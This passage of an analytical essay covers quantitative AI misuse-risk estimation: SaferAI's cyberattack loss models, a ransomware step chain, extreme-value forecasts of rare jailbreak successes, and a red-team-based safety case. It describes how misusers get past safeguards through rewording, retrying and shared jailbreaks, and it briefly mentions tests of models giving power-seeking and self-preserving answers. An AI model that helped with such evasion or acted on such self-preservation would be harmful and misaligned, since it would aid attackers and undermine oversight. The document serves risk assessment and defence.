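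With grades of 1, 3 and 5, the effective number of items in the list of 100 requests is 76, compared with 1.2 under the true severities. The compressed scale therefore gives a much more stable score, but it ranks Models A and B in the wrong order.

The top level is the hardest to weight because it has no upper limit. With a tail index below 1, its mean severity depends mostly on the assumed largest loss, which graders cannot determine from a request or an answer. An estimate of that loss has to come from a model of the attacks.

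## Nine cyberattack models: from benchmark scores to expected annual loss

In December 2025 SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on managing AI risk, published nine risk models of cyberattacks. Each uses an AI model's scores on hacking tests to estimate the resulting annual loss worldwide, in dollars. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) set out the general method in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. They argue that AI companies' safety rules limit what a model can do, which is only the source of the risk, and that regulators need an estimate of the harm itself.

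The nine scenarios range from invoice redirection by amateurs to the theft of missile designs by a state. The seven in between are data theft, the sale of stolen log-ins, attacks that knock websites offline, ransomware against small and large companies, and sabotage of small and large power utilities.

### From attackers to dollars

Every scenario uses the same chain of factors:

$$\text{annual loss}=\text{attackers}\times\text{attempts per attacker}\times\Pr(\text{success})\times\text{damage per success}$$

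SaferAI's most detailed scenario is ransomware against small companies. A group of about ten criminals breaks in through an unpatched web application, copies the company's data, encrypts the originals and demands money. SaferAI's best guess is that, without AI, ten such groups would each make 200 attempts a year, and each successful attack would cause $815,000 of damage. Most of the damage is the cost of recovery, and $165,000 is ransom.

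To estimate the chance of success, SaferAI splits the attack into steps taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of what hackers do. An attack succeeds only if every step does, so the steps multiply. The nine uncertain steps are getting in, running code, gaining higher privileges, exploring the network, spreading to other machines, collecting data, controlling the attack remotely, sending the data out and encrypting the files:

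$$0.6\times0.5\times0.7\times0.85\times0.65\times0.9\times0.9\times0.85\times0.8\approx0.064$$

Ten groups, 200 attempts, a 6.4% chance of success and $815,000 of damage give a loss of about $104 million a year.

Some of these inputs are weak. SaferAI estimated ten groups by multiplying an assumed 700 ransomware crews by four rough fractions, and it puts the plausible range at one to 40. For the number of attempts, three lines of reasoning gave 150, 350 and 400, and SaferAI chose 200. One encouraging check is that if all ransomware criminals earned as much per person as those in the scenario, ransoms worldwide would total about $600 million a year, compared with the $813 million that the analysis firm Chainalysis counted in 2024. But this check covers only ransoms, which are a fifth of the damage.

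The calculation assumes that attackers can use all of the AI model's abilities, because they have either broken its safeguards or downloaded an open-weight model. This sets the probability of a miss to 1 in the formula for expected harm. SaferAI suggests adding a factor for the chance that an attacker gets past the safeguards. The miss rate per request would usually understate this chance, since a determined attacker can keep trying.

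### From test scores to estimates

SaferAI tied each factor that AI might change to one of two tests. BountyBench uses real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. It informs the estimates of how many groups attack, how often they try and how well they get in. Cybench has 40 hacking puzzles from competitions, ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve each. It informs the estimates of damage and of the later steps of an attack, such as spreading through the network.

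The risk models use the hardest task that the AI model can solve, rather than its percentage score, and assume that it can also solve every easier one. In practice, a system can solve hard tasks and fail easier ones. The best system on BountyBench in October 2025 had found five flaws, ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st out of 47 from easiest to hardest. SaferAI added up these ranks to get 113, then counted how many tasks, starting from the easiest, it could include before the sum of their ranks passed 113. Since $1+2+\dots+14=105$ and adding 15 gives 120, it placed the system at level 14. A system that solved only the 25th, 41st and 47th tasks would also have a total of 113 and be placed at level 14, although it might be far more useful to a skilled attacker.

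No data connect these levels to real attacks, so SaferAI asked experts for estimates. It used a version of the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, see each other's reasoning and then revise. SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. A typical question was how likely a certain group would be to complete a certain step using an AI that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty. Each expert gave the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. They then discussed their answers in an online workshop run by experienced forecasters, and answered again.

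Each expert gave 50 sets of estimates for one scenario, one for each of ten factors at five levels of difficulty. According to SaferAI's later post *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, this took eight weeks and cost $10,000. SaferAI therefore used human experts only for ransomware against small companies. For the other eight scenarios, it prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, to answer as five characters, such as a malware analyst and a network defender. A human expert checked the answers for implausible values.

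The last stage is Monte Carlo sampling. A computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for each factor from the range the expert gave, and multiplies the values. It repeats this many times (100,000 for the published small-company figures) to produce a distribution of possible annual losses.

### How far AI raises the estimates

SaferAI compared attacks without AI to attacks with the best AI of October 2025 and with a hypothetical AI that solves the hardest tasks SaferAI used from each test. The table shows the results of multiplying the simulated experts' most likely values for the small-company scenario.

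| Factor | No AI | AI of October 2025 | AI that saturates both tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attempts per group each year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Chance of success | 6.4% | 11.0% | 14.1% |
| Damage per success | $0.82 million | $0.91 million | $0.95 million |
| Product per year | $104 million | $258 million | $590 million |

On these figures, the AI of October 2025 multiplies the expected loss by about 2.5, and saturation multiplies it by 5.7. The figures are products of most likely values, which are not the same as means, and the uncertainty is much larger than either increase. For the AI of October 2025, the middle 90% of simulated losses runs from $9 million to $1.7 billion.

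Measured in logarithms, so that the factors' contributions add up, the better chance of success accounts for about 60% of the first increase and damage per attack for only 13%. In this scenario, AI mostly increases the number of ordinary attacks criminals carry out and has little effect on how bad each one is.

The same level of AI ability had very different effects in other scenarios. With the AI of October 2025, the expected loss rose in seven of the nine scenarios and fell in the other two, ransomware against large companies and state espionage. It rose most for amateur invoice fraud, where the simulated experts thought AI would help with writing personal emails and researching victims. SaferAI found no clear relation between the attackers' skill and the size of the increase. We therefore can't use one multiplier to convert a benchmark score into harm for all kinds of attack.

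The two falls are probably not real. The simulated experts did argue that clumsy AI tools could slow down skilled attackers. But SaferAI also found that they gave narrower and more symmetric ranges than those in the baseline, which lowers the mean even if the best guess stays the same. SaferAI described quantities such as damage with a PERT distribution, a smooth curve with a lowest value $a$, a most likely value $m$ and a highest value $b$. Its mean is

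$$\mu=\frac{a+4m+b}{6}$$

A range of 0 to 60 with a most likely value of 10 has a mean of 16.7, while narrowing the range to 5 to 15 around the same most likely value lowers the mean to 10. This change cuts the estimate by 40%, and making it for two factors cuts their product by 64%. An apparent benefit of AI can therefore come entirely from a shorter upper tail.

### Where simulated and human experts disagree

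SaferAI could compare human experts with simulated ones only on ransomware against small companies. The simulated experts' probability estimates differed from the human ones by less than 6% on average and by at most 15%. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of groups or the damage, were up to 70% lower. If the estimates of groups, attempts and damage were each 70% too low, the estimated annual loss would be too low by a factor of about 37. This helps explain why the human experts estimated a much larger increase in total risk, in places more than ten times as large.

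The human experts also disagreed with each other more about quantities than about probabilities, and more so for harder tasks. This is partly because a probability can't exceed 1. In the small-company scenario, the chance of success can rise at most 16-fold, from 6.4% to 100%. The number of attackers and the damage have no such limit. These are also the inputs closest to exposure and severity, so the good agreement on probabilities doesn't show that a language model could supply severity weights for a misuse test.

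The simulated experts also erred by sometimes estimating less risk for an AI that could solve a harder task, even though they were told it could solve all the easier ones too. People made mistakes as well. One gave a value that was a third of the no-AI baseline, and another gave the same answer at every level of ability. *Scalable Delphi* (2026), which develops a way to evaluate simulated panels, cites an earlier study in which language models' ratings of scenarios correlated only moderately with people's. SaferAI itself wants more validation before anyone relies heavily on simulated experts.

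SaferAI may also have assigned the wrong level to the human experts' estimates for the AI of October 2025. It had rated that AI at level 14 on BountyBench, but the experts had considered only five of the tasks, so SaferAI chose one of those five. Its appendix ranks the chosen task 13th in one place and 16th in another, and the task's description matches the 16th. If 16th is correct, SaferAI should have chosen the 3rd-ranked task under its own rule, and the human estimates for that AI are probably too high.

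### A mean above most of the estimates

The mean of the human experts' distribution of annual losses lay above its interquartile range, the middle half of the values. More than three quarters of the simulated losses were therefore smaller than the average. To see how spread out such a distribution must be, suppose it is lognormal, with $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the logarithm. The mean is $e^{\sigma^2/2}$ times the median and the upper quartile is $e^{0.674\sigma}$ times the median, so the mean is higher when

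$$\frac{\sigma^2}{2}>0.674\,\sigma\quad\Longrightarrow\quad\sigma>1.35$$

At that point the 95th percentile is about 85 times the 5th, and the largest quarter of the values accounts for three quarters of the mean.

This tail reflects uncertainty about the average loss, not variation between attacks. A single expert can produce it. If eight experts estimated an annual loss of $200 million and the ninth estimated $5 billion, the average would be $733 million, far above most of the estimates. The human experts' tails grew heavier as the AI became more capable, which makes sense, because nobody had yet seen an AI that could saturate both tests. The simulated experts' tails did not follow this pattern, and these experts were least uncertain about the AI of October 2025.

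### What a cap on damage leaves out

A PERT distribution has a maximum value, so it can't have a power-law tail. SaferAI's baseline for the cost of recovery in the small-company scenario has a 5th percentile of $0.3 million, a most likely value of $0.65 million and a 95th percentile of $1.5 million. A PERT distribution fitted to these three numbers has a maximum of about $2.2 million and a mean of $0.83 million.

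The range expresses uncertainty about average damage, so an expert could in principle allow for rare disasters by raising the average. SaferAI acknowledges that this is hard to do intuitively, that damage per attack probably has a fat tail, and that modelling the tail separately would probably make the estimates more accurate. An expert who pictured ordinary attacks would leave most of the tail out of the average.

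To see how much this could matter, treat the range as the spread of costs between attacks. Keep the lower 95% as it is, but let the worst 5%, those above $u=\$1.5$ million, follow a power law with a tail index of 0.7, as in the historical data on breaches. If no attack can cost more than $B$, the average cost of the worst 5% is

$$u\left(1+\frac{(B/u)^{0.3}-1}{0.3}\right)$$

The other 95% contribute $0.74 million to the overall mean.

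| Largest possible loss | Mean cost per attack |
|---|---|
| $2.2 million (PERT) | $0.83 million |
| $10 million | $1.0 million |
| $100 million | $1.5 million |
| $1 billion | $2.3 million |
| $10 billion | $4.1 million |

All five rows have the same 5th and 95th percentiles, but their means vary by a factor of five. The lower rows are unrealistic for this scenario, since the victims have revenues of $10 million to $50 million and a single attack on one is unlikely to cost $1 billion. A cap of $100 million would raise the mean by about 75%, which is small compared with the other uncertainties. GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* points out that cybercrime does its harm through many separate incidents rather than one catastrophe, which is another reason a cap may be tolerable here.

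It is much less tolerable for attacks that spread or hit shared infrastructure. In SaferAI's scenario for a large utility, about a million customers lose power. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* models worms that destroy data, like WannaCry and NotPetya, which spread around the world in 2017. One release of such a worm can damage thousands of organisations, so the damage to a typical victim is a poor predictor of the largest possible loss.

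A cap can also hide AI's effect on severity. Suppose AI doubled the share of attacks that cost more than $1.5 million, from 5% to 10%. The mean cost would rise by about 5% with the PERT distribution, but by 46% with the power-law tail and a limit of $100 million. An evaluator who used the PERT distribution could therefore conclude that AI hardly affects severity. If AI only made attacks more frequent, the cap would not have this effect, because it would change the losses with and without AI by the same proportion.

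SaferAI notes that decision-makers may prefer to know the probability that losses exceed a certain amount, rather than the expected loss. The estimate of that probability would still be wrong if the amount were above the cap, because it would be zero.

### When the tests run out

The estimates for "current" AI are now over a year old. In October 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% of the Cybench tasks it attempted, and the best result on BountyBench was 12.5%. By February 2026, Anthropic had reported that Claude Opus 4.6 solved nearly all of its Cybench tasks given 30 tries at each, so Cybench now does little to distinguish the strongest models. The BountyBench figure was out of date even when SaferAI used it, because the public leaderboard had no results for the newer models, and it must be far too low for the models of December 2026.

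SaferAI's estimates stop at the hardest task it asked experts about, so every AI model that can solve this task has the same estimated loss, however capable it is. A severity scale that ends at 5 has a similar fault. The estimate for saturation could still serve as a rough minimum for today's models, if it was accurate and if harm keeps rising with ability.

Saturating Cybench alone has little effect on the estimated loss. In the table for the small-company scenario, raising only the Cybench factors to their saturated values increases the annual loss from $258 million to $277 million, while raising only the BountyBench factors increases it to about $544 million. *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment* reports that the human experts' estimates also depended much more on BountyBench. SaferAI suggests that BountyBench tasks are harder and closer to real attacks. By these estimates, even a jump from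 55% to 100% on Cybench would be a poor guide to losses from this kind of ransomware.

Neither test measures everything the estimates depend on. SaferAI used Cybench for the step in which criminals pressure the victim to pay, partly because some Cybench puzzles involve encryption. Several human experts doubted that an AI's skill at hacking puzzles is strong evidence of its skill at negotiation.

### Explicit numbers and their critics

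SaferAI describes its results as illustrative and warns against using them directly for decisions without further validation. It has not yet checked them against records of real incidents. It also assumes that defenders don't improve as AI does, although they can use AI too.

In the discussion below SaferAI's post, a commenter named Fabien argued that it would be better to describe an AI model fully to experts and ask them to estimate the total annual damage. He doubted that benchmark scores are very informative about the potential impact of Mythos Preview, a later Anthropic model. He also objected to multiplying separate averages, because more criminals will attempt attacks if they become very profitable, and companies will spend more on defence if losses grow. Experts can allow for both effects when they estimate the total, which isn't possible with a fixed chain of factors. He added that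 if experts agree on each narrow question but not on the total, multiplying the factors merely hides their disagreement in assumptions that SaferAI chose.

The point about profit is another example of the covariance problem. If AI increases attempts most for the most damaging attacks, multiplying averages underestimates the total. A strong response from defenders would have the opposite effect. SaferAI replied that it could model such links, but that experts would have to estimate even more numbers, and poor estimates might do more harm than good.

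SaferAI's main defence is that explicit numbers make disagreements easier to see. Two experts may both call a risk "significant" while expecting very different losses, or disagree about a total because they are imagining different attacks. If each has to estimate the number of groups, the chance of every step and the damage, others can see where they differ. SaferAI said that experts found narrow questions easier, and cited older research in which breaking a question down improved estimates. But it conceded that errors in combining the answers could cancel this gain, and that it hadn't compared these detailed estimates with direct estimates of the total. It would like to use both, correcting the detailed estimates with the direct ones. It also agreed that reliance on two benchmarks is probably the main limitation, and is working on adding realistic simulated networks, transcripts and incident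 records.

Murray and colleagues add that a numerical estimate is easier to prove wrong. If a risk model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and recorded losses don't change, someone can look for the mistake. This check should work fairly well for ransomware attacks on small companies, which are frequent enough to produce a steady annual total. It would work badly for attacks on power grids or for worldwide worms, because the expected loss can be high even if many years pass without a disaster.

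SaferAI compares its work to the first probabilistic study of nuclear reactor accidents, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975 and partly rejected four years later. The study's probabilities were disputed, but it found that seemingly minor events contributed most to the risk, and the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 began with events of that kind. The comparison supports publishing rough estimates so that others can correct them, but it gives no reason to trust the first estimates. Fabien also thought that the calculation contributes much more to the analysis of a reactor, whereas for cyberattacks most of the difficulty is in deciding what to include.

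## Forecasting rare model failures: a tail in the chance of a miss

SaferAI's risk models set the chance of a miss to 1. The chance is usually far lower behind working safeguards, and it can differ between requests by a factor of millions. Suppose one request in 1,000 always gets a harmful answer and the rest never do. A test of 300 requests then has a 74% chance of containing none of the dangerous requests, in which case the measured miss rate is zero. A service that receives a million requests with the same mix would give about 1,000 harmful answers.

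In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) proposed a way to predict failures like these from a test in which none occurred. They estimate each query's elicitation probability, which is the probability that it produces a harmful answer and the $p_i$ in the formula for expected harm. A tester who records only one answer to a query, a refusal, can't tell whether its elicitation probability is one in a million or one in three.

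### Three measures of risk

Suppose users send $n$ queries with elicitation probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_n$. The worst-query risk is the highest of these probabilities. The behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose probability exceeds a chosen threshold, such as 0.5. The aggregate risk is the probability of at least one harmful answer if the model answers each query once:

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

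If each of 100,000 queries has a one in 100,000 chance of causing a failure, the aggregate risk is 63% and the worst-query risk is 0.001%. The aggregate risk is the same if one query has a 63% chance of causing a failure and the other 99,999 have none. Blocking a single query would remove the risk in the second case but would barely reduce it in the first.

Jones and colleagues measured elicitation probabilities in three ways. The first was the probability of a fixed sentence containing hazardous information. A language model assigns a probability to each successive piece of text, so this measure takes only one pass through the model, but it ignores every other wording of the same information. The second was the probability of one keyword, given the start of that sentence. This probability is higher, but it assumes that the attacker can write the start of the model's answer. The third was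 the share of many sampled answers that contained the keyword. This is closest to a real jailbreak but takes the most compute. Some of the keywords are ordinary words such as "red" and "flow", so a match is weak evidence of harm.

### From the ten highest scores to a forecast

The method converts each probability into a score, using natural logarithms:

$$\psi=-\log(-\log p)$$

Probabilities can't exceed 1, but the transform turns them into scores that can take any value. A probability of one in a million becomes a score of −2.63, and one half becomes 0.37.

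Extreme value theory describes the largest values in big samples. Under fairly general conditions, the rescaled maximum approaches one of three families of distribution, whatever the details of the original one. Jones and colleagues assume that the scores belong to the Gumbel family. The chance that a Gumbel variable with location $\mu$ and scale $\beta$ exceeds a large $x$ is

$$1-\exp\left(-e^{-(x-\mu)/\beta}\right)\approx e^{-(x-\mu)/\beta}$$

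The logarithm of this chance is a straight line in $x$. So if $S(\psi)$ is the share of queries that score above $\psi$, then among the highest scores

$$\log S(\psi)\approx a\psi+b$$

with a negative slope $a$. Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test. Only one query in $n$ exceeds the score at which $S=1/n$, so the forecast for a deployment of $n$ queries is

$$\psi_n=-\frac{\log n+b}{a},\qquad p_n=\exp\left(-e^{-\psi_n}\right)$$

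They print this formula with the sign of $b$ reversed. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, give the correct form.

Suppose that after a test of 1,000 queries the fitted line puts the top 1% of queries at a probability of one in a million or more, and the top 0.1% at one in 10,000 or more. Then $a=-5.68$ and $b=-19.52$. For 100,000 queries, $\log n$ is 11.51, the forecast score is −1.41, and the worst-query risk is 1.7%. With the misprinted sign, the risk would be 99.6%. On this line, each tenfold increase in queries raises the worst-query risk to the power of two thirds.

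| Queries | Worst-query risk | Aggregate risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01% | 0.13% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | 1.3% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% | 12% |
| 1 million | 6.5% | 74% |
| 10 million | 16% | Almost 100% |

The behaviour frequency at a threshold of 10% is about one in 2.6 million. If the line holds over the whole range, queries rarer than one in 1,000 account for about 91% of the expected misses, and a test of 1,000 queries would contain about one such query.

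Extreme value theory doesn't guarantee that the Gumbel family is the right one. Jones and colleagues justify it by analogy with training. Language models improve in a regular way with more training, and drawing more queries and keeping the best is also a kind of optimisation. The analogy is suggestive at most, so the case for the method depends on how well it predicts.

### How accurate the forecasts were

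The main experiments covered ten questions about dangerous chemicals and nine about biological agents. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 queries for each question. Jones and colleagues tested worst-query risk in Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base model of each. They used 100 to 1,000 test queries to forecast the worst-query risk among 10,000 to 90,000 others, up to 900 times as many. Their baseline fitted a bell curve to all the scores, so ordinary queries determined its tail.

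| Quantity | Test queries | Average error, ten-point line | Average error, bell curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 100 to 1,000 | 50-fold | 250-fold |
| Behaviour frequency | 100 to 1,000 | 6-fold | 4,500-fold |
| Aggregate risk | 1,000 | 20-fold | 330-fold |

These are averages on a logarithmic scale. The line's forecasts of worst-query risk were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. If that figure and the 50-fold average cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by more than 3,000-fold on average. Increasing the number of test queries from 100 to 1,000 cut the average error from about 100-fold to about 20-fold. The line's forecasts were too low in 34% of cases and the bell curve's in 72%, which matters because a low forecast gives false reassurance.

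In a smaller experiment, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered each of 10,000 queries at least 100 times. The forecasts were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average, compared with 3 for assuming that the highest probability in the test would remain the highest. But sampling 100 answers can't detect very small probabilities, so these were easier cases. The method also worked fairly well on power-seeking and self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions.

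None of these "deployments" was larger than 500,000 queries. Forecasting failures over a billion queries from a sample of 1,000 means extending the line by six orders of magnitude, and nobody has checked whether it holds that far.

### Tests and extensions from 2026

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, made elicitation probabilities cheaper to measure. They altered a model's internal activations so that it complied more often, sampled $k$ answers from the altered model, and corrected for the alteration:

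$$\hat p=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\frac{P_{\text{original}}(x_j)}{P_{\text{altered}}(x_j)}\,h(x_j)$$

Here $h(x_j)$ is 1 if answer $x_j$ is harmful and 0 otherwise. The method matched brute-force sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers, but it needs access to the model's weights.

Two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, each gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests without jailbreaks when they always chose the most likely next word. With 10,000 random samples per request, they gave at least one harmful answer to 74% and 64% of the requests, respectively. One question about spreading xenophobic attitudes had about a one-in-a-million chance of getting a harmful answer from Microsoft's Phi-4. A harmless-looking rewording raised that chance to 19% and hardly changed the severity of the request. An attacker can therefore move far along the tail in miss probability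 and still get the harm they want.

Angell and colleagues also used 30% of their reworded queries to predict the worst-query risk among the other 70%, and the predictions were close. This is much easier than extrapolating a hundredfold, and a random split would put rewordings of the same request in both groups.

Schwarzer and Niekum got less encouraging results when they tested the ten-point line on eleven open models. They used real prompts marked as toxic in the WildChat collection and measured the probability that a reply begins with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for every model. At the deployment size where each model's forecast did worst, the true worst-query risk was typically five to 246 times the forecast. Each test set had only 44 prompts, so these figures probably overstate the error of forecasts from larger test sets.

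Schwarzer and Niekum trace such errors partly to tails that curve and partly to rare kinds of prompt that the test lacks. In a game where users try to extract a password, machine-optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts. A test of 44 prompts has an 87% chance of containing none of them, while a deployment of 891 has a 94% chance of containing at least one. If the test contains none, the fitted line describes only the ordinary prompts, and a better curve wouldn't help because the test has no data on the attacks. They instead retrained the model to make its tail easier to forecast, which cut the squared error about 60-fold in the password game. On the toxic prompts, their first attempts ruined the model's replies, but a gentler version cut the error about threefold.

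### When both tails are heavy

A tail in miss probability and a tail in severity cause different problems. A probability can't exceed 1, so its mean is always finite, and testers can learn about its tail by sending more queries or extrapolating. Severity has no such limit, and testers can't learn about it by testing the model more thoroughly.

The two tails matter most in combination. Let $c_p$ and $c_s$ be the standard deviations of miss probability and severity, each divided by its mean, and let $\rho$ be their correlation. The covariance identity then becomes

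$$\frac{\text{mean harm}}{\text{mean miss probability}\times\text{mean severity}}=1+\rho\,c_p\,c_s$$

If either the miss probability or the severity is the same for every request, the ratio is 1, however heavy the other's tail. If both vary widely, even a tiny correlation between them matters, as it did for Model A in the list of 100 requests. Suppose 1% of requests have a miss probability of 10% and the rest 0.01%, while 1% have a severity of 10,000 and the rest 1.

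| Which requests are severe | Average miss rate | Correlation | Mean harm per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| The easily elicited ones | 0.11% | 1 | 10 |
| A random 1% | 0.11% | 0 | 0.11 |
| Only hard-to-elicit ones | 0.11% | −0.01 | 0.011 |

The miss rate is the same in every row, but expected harm is 90 times the product of the averages if the easily elicited requests are also the severe ones, and a tenth of that product if safeguards hold on all the severe ones.

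To find out which case holds, a tester would need elicitation probabilities for mild and severe requests from the same model, measured the same way with and without jailbreaks. The tester would also need usage records to measure exposure, and graders who hadn't seen the answers to estimate each request's severity in deaths or dollars. Chen and colleagues' miss rates on Sorry-Bench suggest that safeguards are stronger on severe requests, but when a small test finds no misses in a cell, the true miss rate could still be one in 1,000 or one in a billion.

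Existing studies lack much of the data needed to estimate expected harm. Jones and colleagues did not weight their 19 questions by severity. Angell and colleagues dropped four biosecurity requests from the rewording study because the model used to reword them refused, so some of the most severe requests are missing. The *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) tests eight open-weight models across a range of hazards but does not report each model's results by hazard. It has only 24 original prompts per hazard, and its automated judge still makes too many errors to support reliable margins of error.

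Testers should also fit a separate line for each severity class, because which class is more likely to succeed can change as the number of queries grows. Suppose that among 1,000 test queries, the worst mild one succeeds 1% of the time and the worst severe one succeeds one time in a million. Suppose also that each tenfold increase in queries raises the mild probability to the power 0.8 and the severe one to the power 0.6. At about ten million queries, the worst severe query would be slightly more likely to succeed than the worst mild one, even though safeguards looked 10,000 times stronger on severe requests in the test.

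### Queries that attackers choose

All these forecasts rely on deployment queries coming from the same distribution as test queries. This may be roughly true for ordinary use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, replayed past ChatGPT conversations with new OpenAI models and compared predicted rates of misbehaviour with the rates after release. Most predictions were within a factor of two to five. For GPT-5.4, changes in what users asked would have caused an error of at most about 2.5-fold, and larger errors came mainly from differences between the simulation and the live system. But the study excluded temporary chats and traffic from outside developers' software, where some determined misusers may be.

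The choice of test distribution can change the estimate even without an attacker. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimated how often artificial prompts cause extremely long or repetitive answers in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*. The estimated probabilities varied substantially with how they generated the prompts, and they warn against treating these probabilities as rates in real use.

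Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two distributions can be almost identical by common measures and still have very different worst cases, because adding a few dangerous queries barely changes those measures. As a partial remedy, they show that if high-scoring queries are at most $\rho$ times as common in deployment as in the test, the tester can forecast for $\rho n$ queries instead of $n$. In the numerical example, $\rho = 100$ raises the worst-query risk at 100,000 queries from 1.7% to 16%. No finite $\rho$ covers a kind of attack that the test didn't include.

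Determined misusers break the assumption because they choose queries according to how the model responds. They search for wordings that work, retry them and share them. In the same example, 1,000 fresh queries would produce about 0.001 harmful answers on average. If somebody finds the most effective of 100,000 queries and 1,000 people send it, they would get about 17 harmful answers. Serious attackers put most of this effort into severe requests, so misses and severity can be positively correlated in real use even if safeguards made them negatively correlated in the test.

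## A safety case for misuse safeguards: effort in place of pass rates

A misuser who gets a refusal can try again, so a low pass rate protects people only if trying again takes a lot of time or effort. Suppose two safeguards both have a pass rate of 1%, so a misuser needs about 100 attempts to get each answer. Under the first safeguard, an attempt takes a minute, and getting an answer takes less than two hours. Under the second, the developer also closes the misuser's account after each failure, and if opening another takes a day, getting an answer takes more than three months.

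Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, therefore measure how much time a misuser loses to safeguards. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. This one argues that the expected large-scale harm from an AI assistant with safeguards does not exceed a threshold $T$, which might be a number of deaths or dollars a year. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, a developer can base a release decision on a safeguard test only after working out what level of risk each result corresponds to.

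### From red-team hours to expected harm

The example covers novices, meaning people with little or no experience in the relevant field and less than $30,000 to spend. A misuse attempt is a project that a novice spends more than two weeks on.

The first step is to measure the safeguards. Experts write a set of requests that a novice would need to make along one pathway to harm. A red team, whose members are paid to get past the safeguards, then tries to obtain useful answers to them. Graders score each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 means as helpful as the same assistant without safeguards. The result is a curve for each team member that relates requests fulfilled to time spent evading the safeguards.

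When the system would have banned a red team member, the developer leaves the account open and adds time to the member's score, because closing accounts would slow down the test. A separate team estimates how much time to add. Red team members earn bonuses for success and own no shares in the developer, because a tester who gains from a release has a reason not to try hard.

The second curve relates a novice's chance of success to the time spent on the whole project. Experts estimate it for a world without the assistant and, with the help of capability tests, for an assistant without safeguards. The curve for the safeguarded assistant follows from these estimates and the red team's results. If a novice makes $Q$ requests per month, then $r$ requests take $r/Q$ months without safeguards. If evading the safeguards for those requests takes another $E(r)$ months, then

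$$p_{\text{post}}\left(\frac{r}{Q}+E(r)\right)=p_{\text{pre}}\left(\frac{r}{Q}\right)$$

Here $p_{\text{pre}}$ and $p_{\text{post}}$ are the chances of success without and with safeguards. A novice can still make the same progress, but it takes longer.

Many novices will give up first. Experts therefore estimate a distribution $f(t)$ of how long people are willing to spend, which Clymer and colleagues call willingness to pay. With $a$ attempts a year and average damage $D$ per success, expected annual harm is

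$$R=aD\int_0^\infty p(t)\,f(t)\,dt$$

The harm due to the assistant is $R_{\text{post}}-R_{\text{none}}$, where $R_{\text{none}}$ uses the success curve for a world without the assistant. (The paper's printed formula for $R_{\text{none}}$ contains $p_{\text{pre}}$, evidently by mistake.) *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) argues that this kind of difference should be a core safety metric, and defines harmful capability uplift as the increase in a user's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools already allow.

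### An example with invented numbers

Suppose novices make ten attempts a year, each success does $1 billion of damage, and every month of ordinary work with the assistant takes a novice two more months of evading safeguards. A novice who gives up after three months then makes only as much progress as they would have made in one month without safeguards, and a novice who persists for a year makes only four months' progress.

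| Time before giving up | Share of attempts | Success without assistant | Success without safeguards | Success with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 60% | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |
| 3 months | 30% | 0.1% | 2% | 0.5% |
| 12 months | 10% | 1% | 10% | 3% |
| Average | | 0.13% | 1.9% | 0.45% |
| Expected harm per year | | $13 million | $190 million | $45 million |

The assistant adds $177 million a year in expected harm without safeguards and $32 million with them. If the threshold $T$ is $50 million, the developer can release only the safeguarded version.

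The result depends heavily on the most persistent novices. They make a tenth of the attempts but account for 63% of the harm that the safeguarded assistant adds. If they made a fifth of the attempts, and correspondingly fewer novices gave up after a month, the added harm would be $52 million and the safety case would fail. Nobody has good data on how long would-be attackers persist, so this input comes from expert judgment.

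The added harm also depends on whether safeguards keep slowing users down. Suppose the red team spends two months on evasion and stops after fulfilling a month's worth of requests. If those two months went into finding a single method that works on every later request, a novice who persists for a year gets ten months of unhindered work. With a 10-month success rate of 8%, the assistant would add $82 million a year instead of $32 million. The red team's results up to that point would be the same in both cases, so a developer has to know how the curve continues. Clymer and colleagues recommend letting red teams search for months, including after release.

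Testing after release also accounts for jailbreaks that users find and share. In one of Clymer and colleagues' simulations, a jailbreak suddenly makes all the safeguards useless, and the estimated risk takes three months to pass the threshold. A developer who restores the safeguards or restricts access within one month would be in time. The developer has time to respond because the simulated attacks are long projects. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that this approach would not work for harms that take only a few days or a few requests, and leave these as an open problem.

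### What one success costs

Money is another measure of effort. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* proposes it for tests of hacking ability, where a model that rarely succeeds may still be useful to an attacker who can run it many times. Irregular, a company that tests the cyber capabilities of AI models, defines the expected cost per success as

$$\frac{\text{total cost of all runs}}{\text{number of successes}}=\frac{\text{average cost per run}}{\text{success rate}}$$

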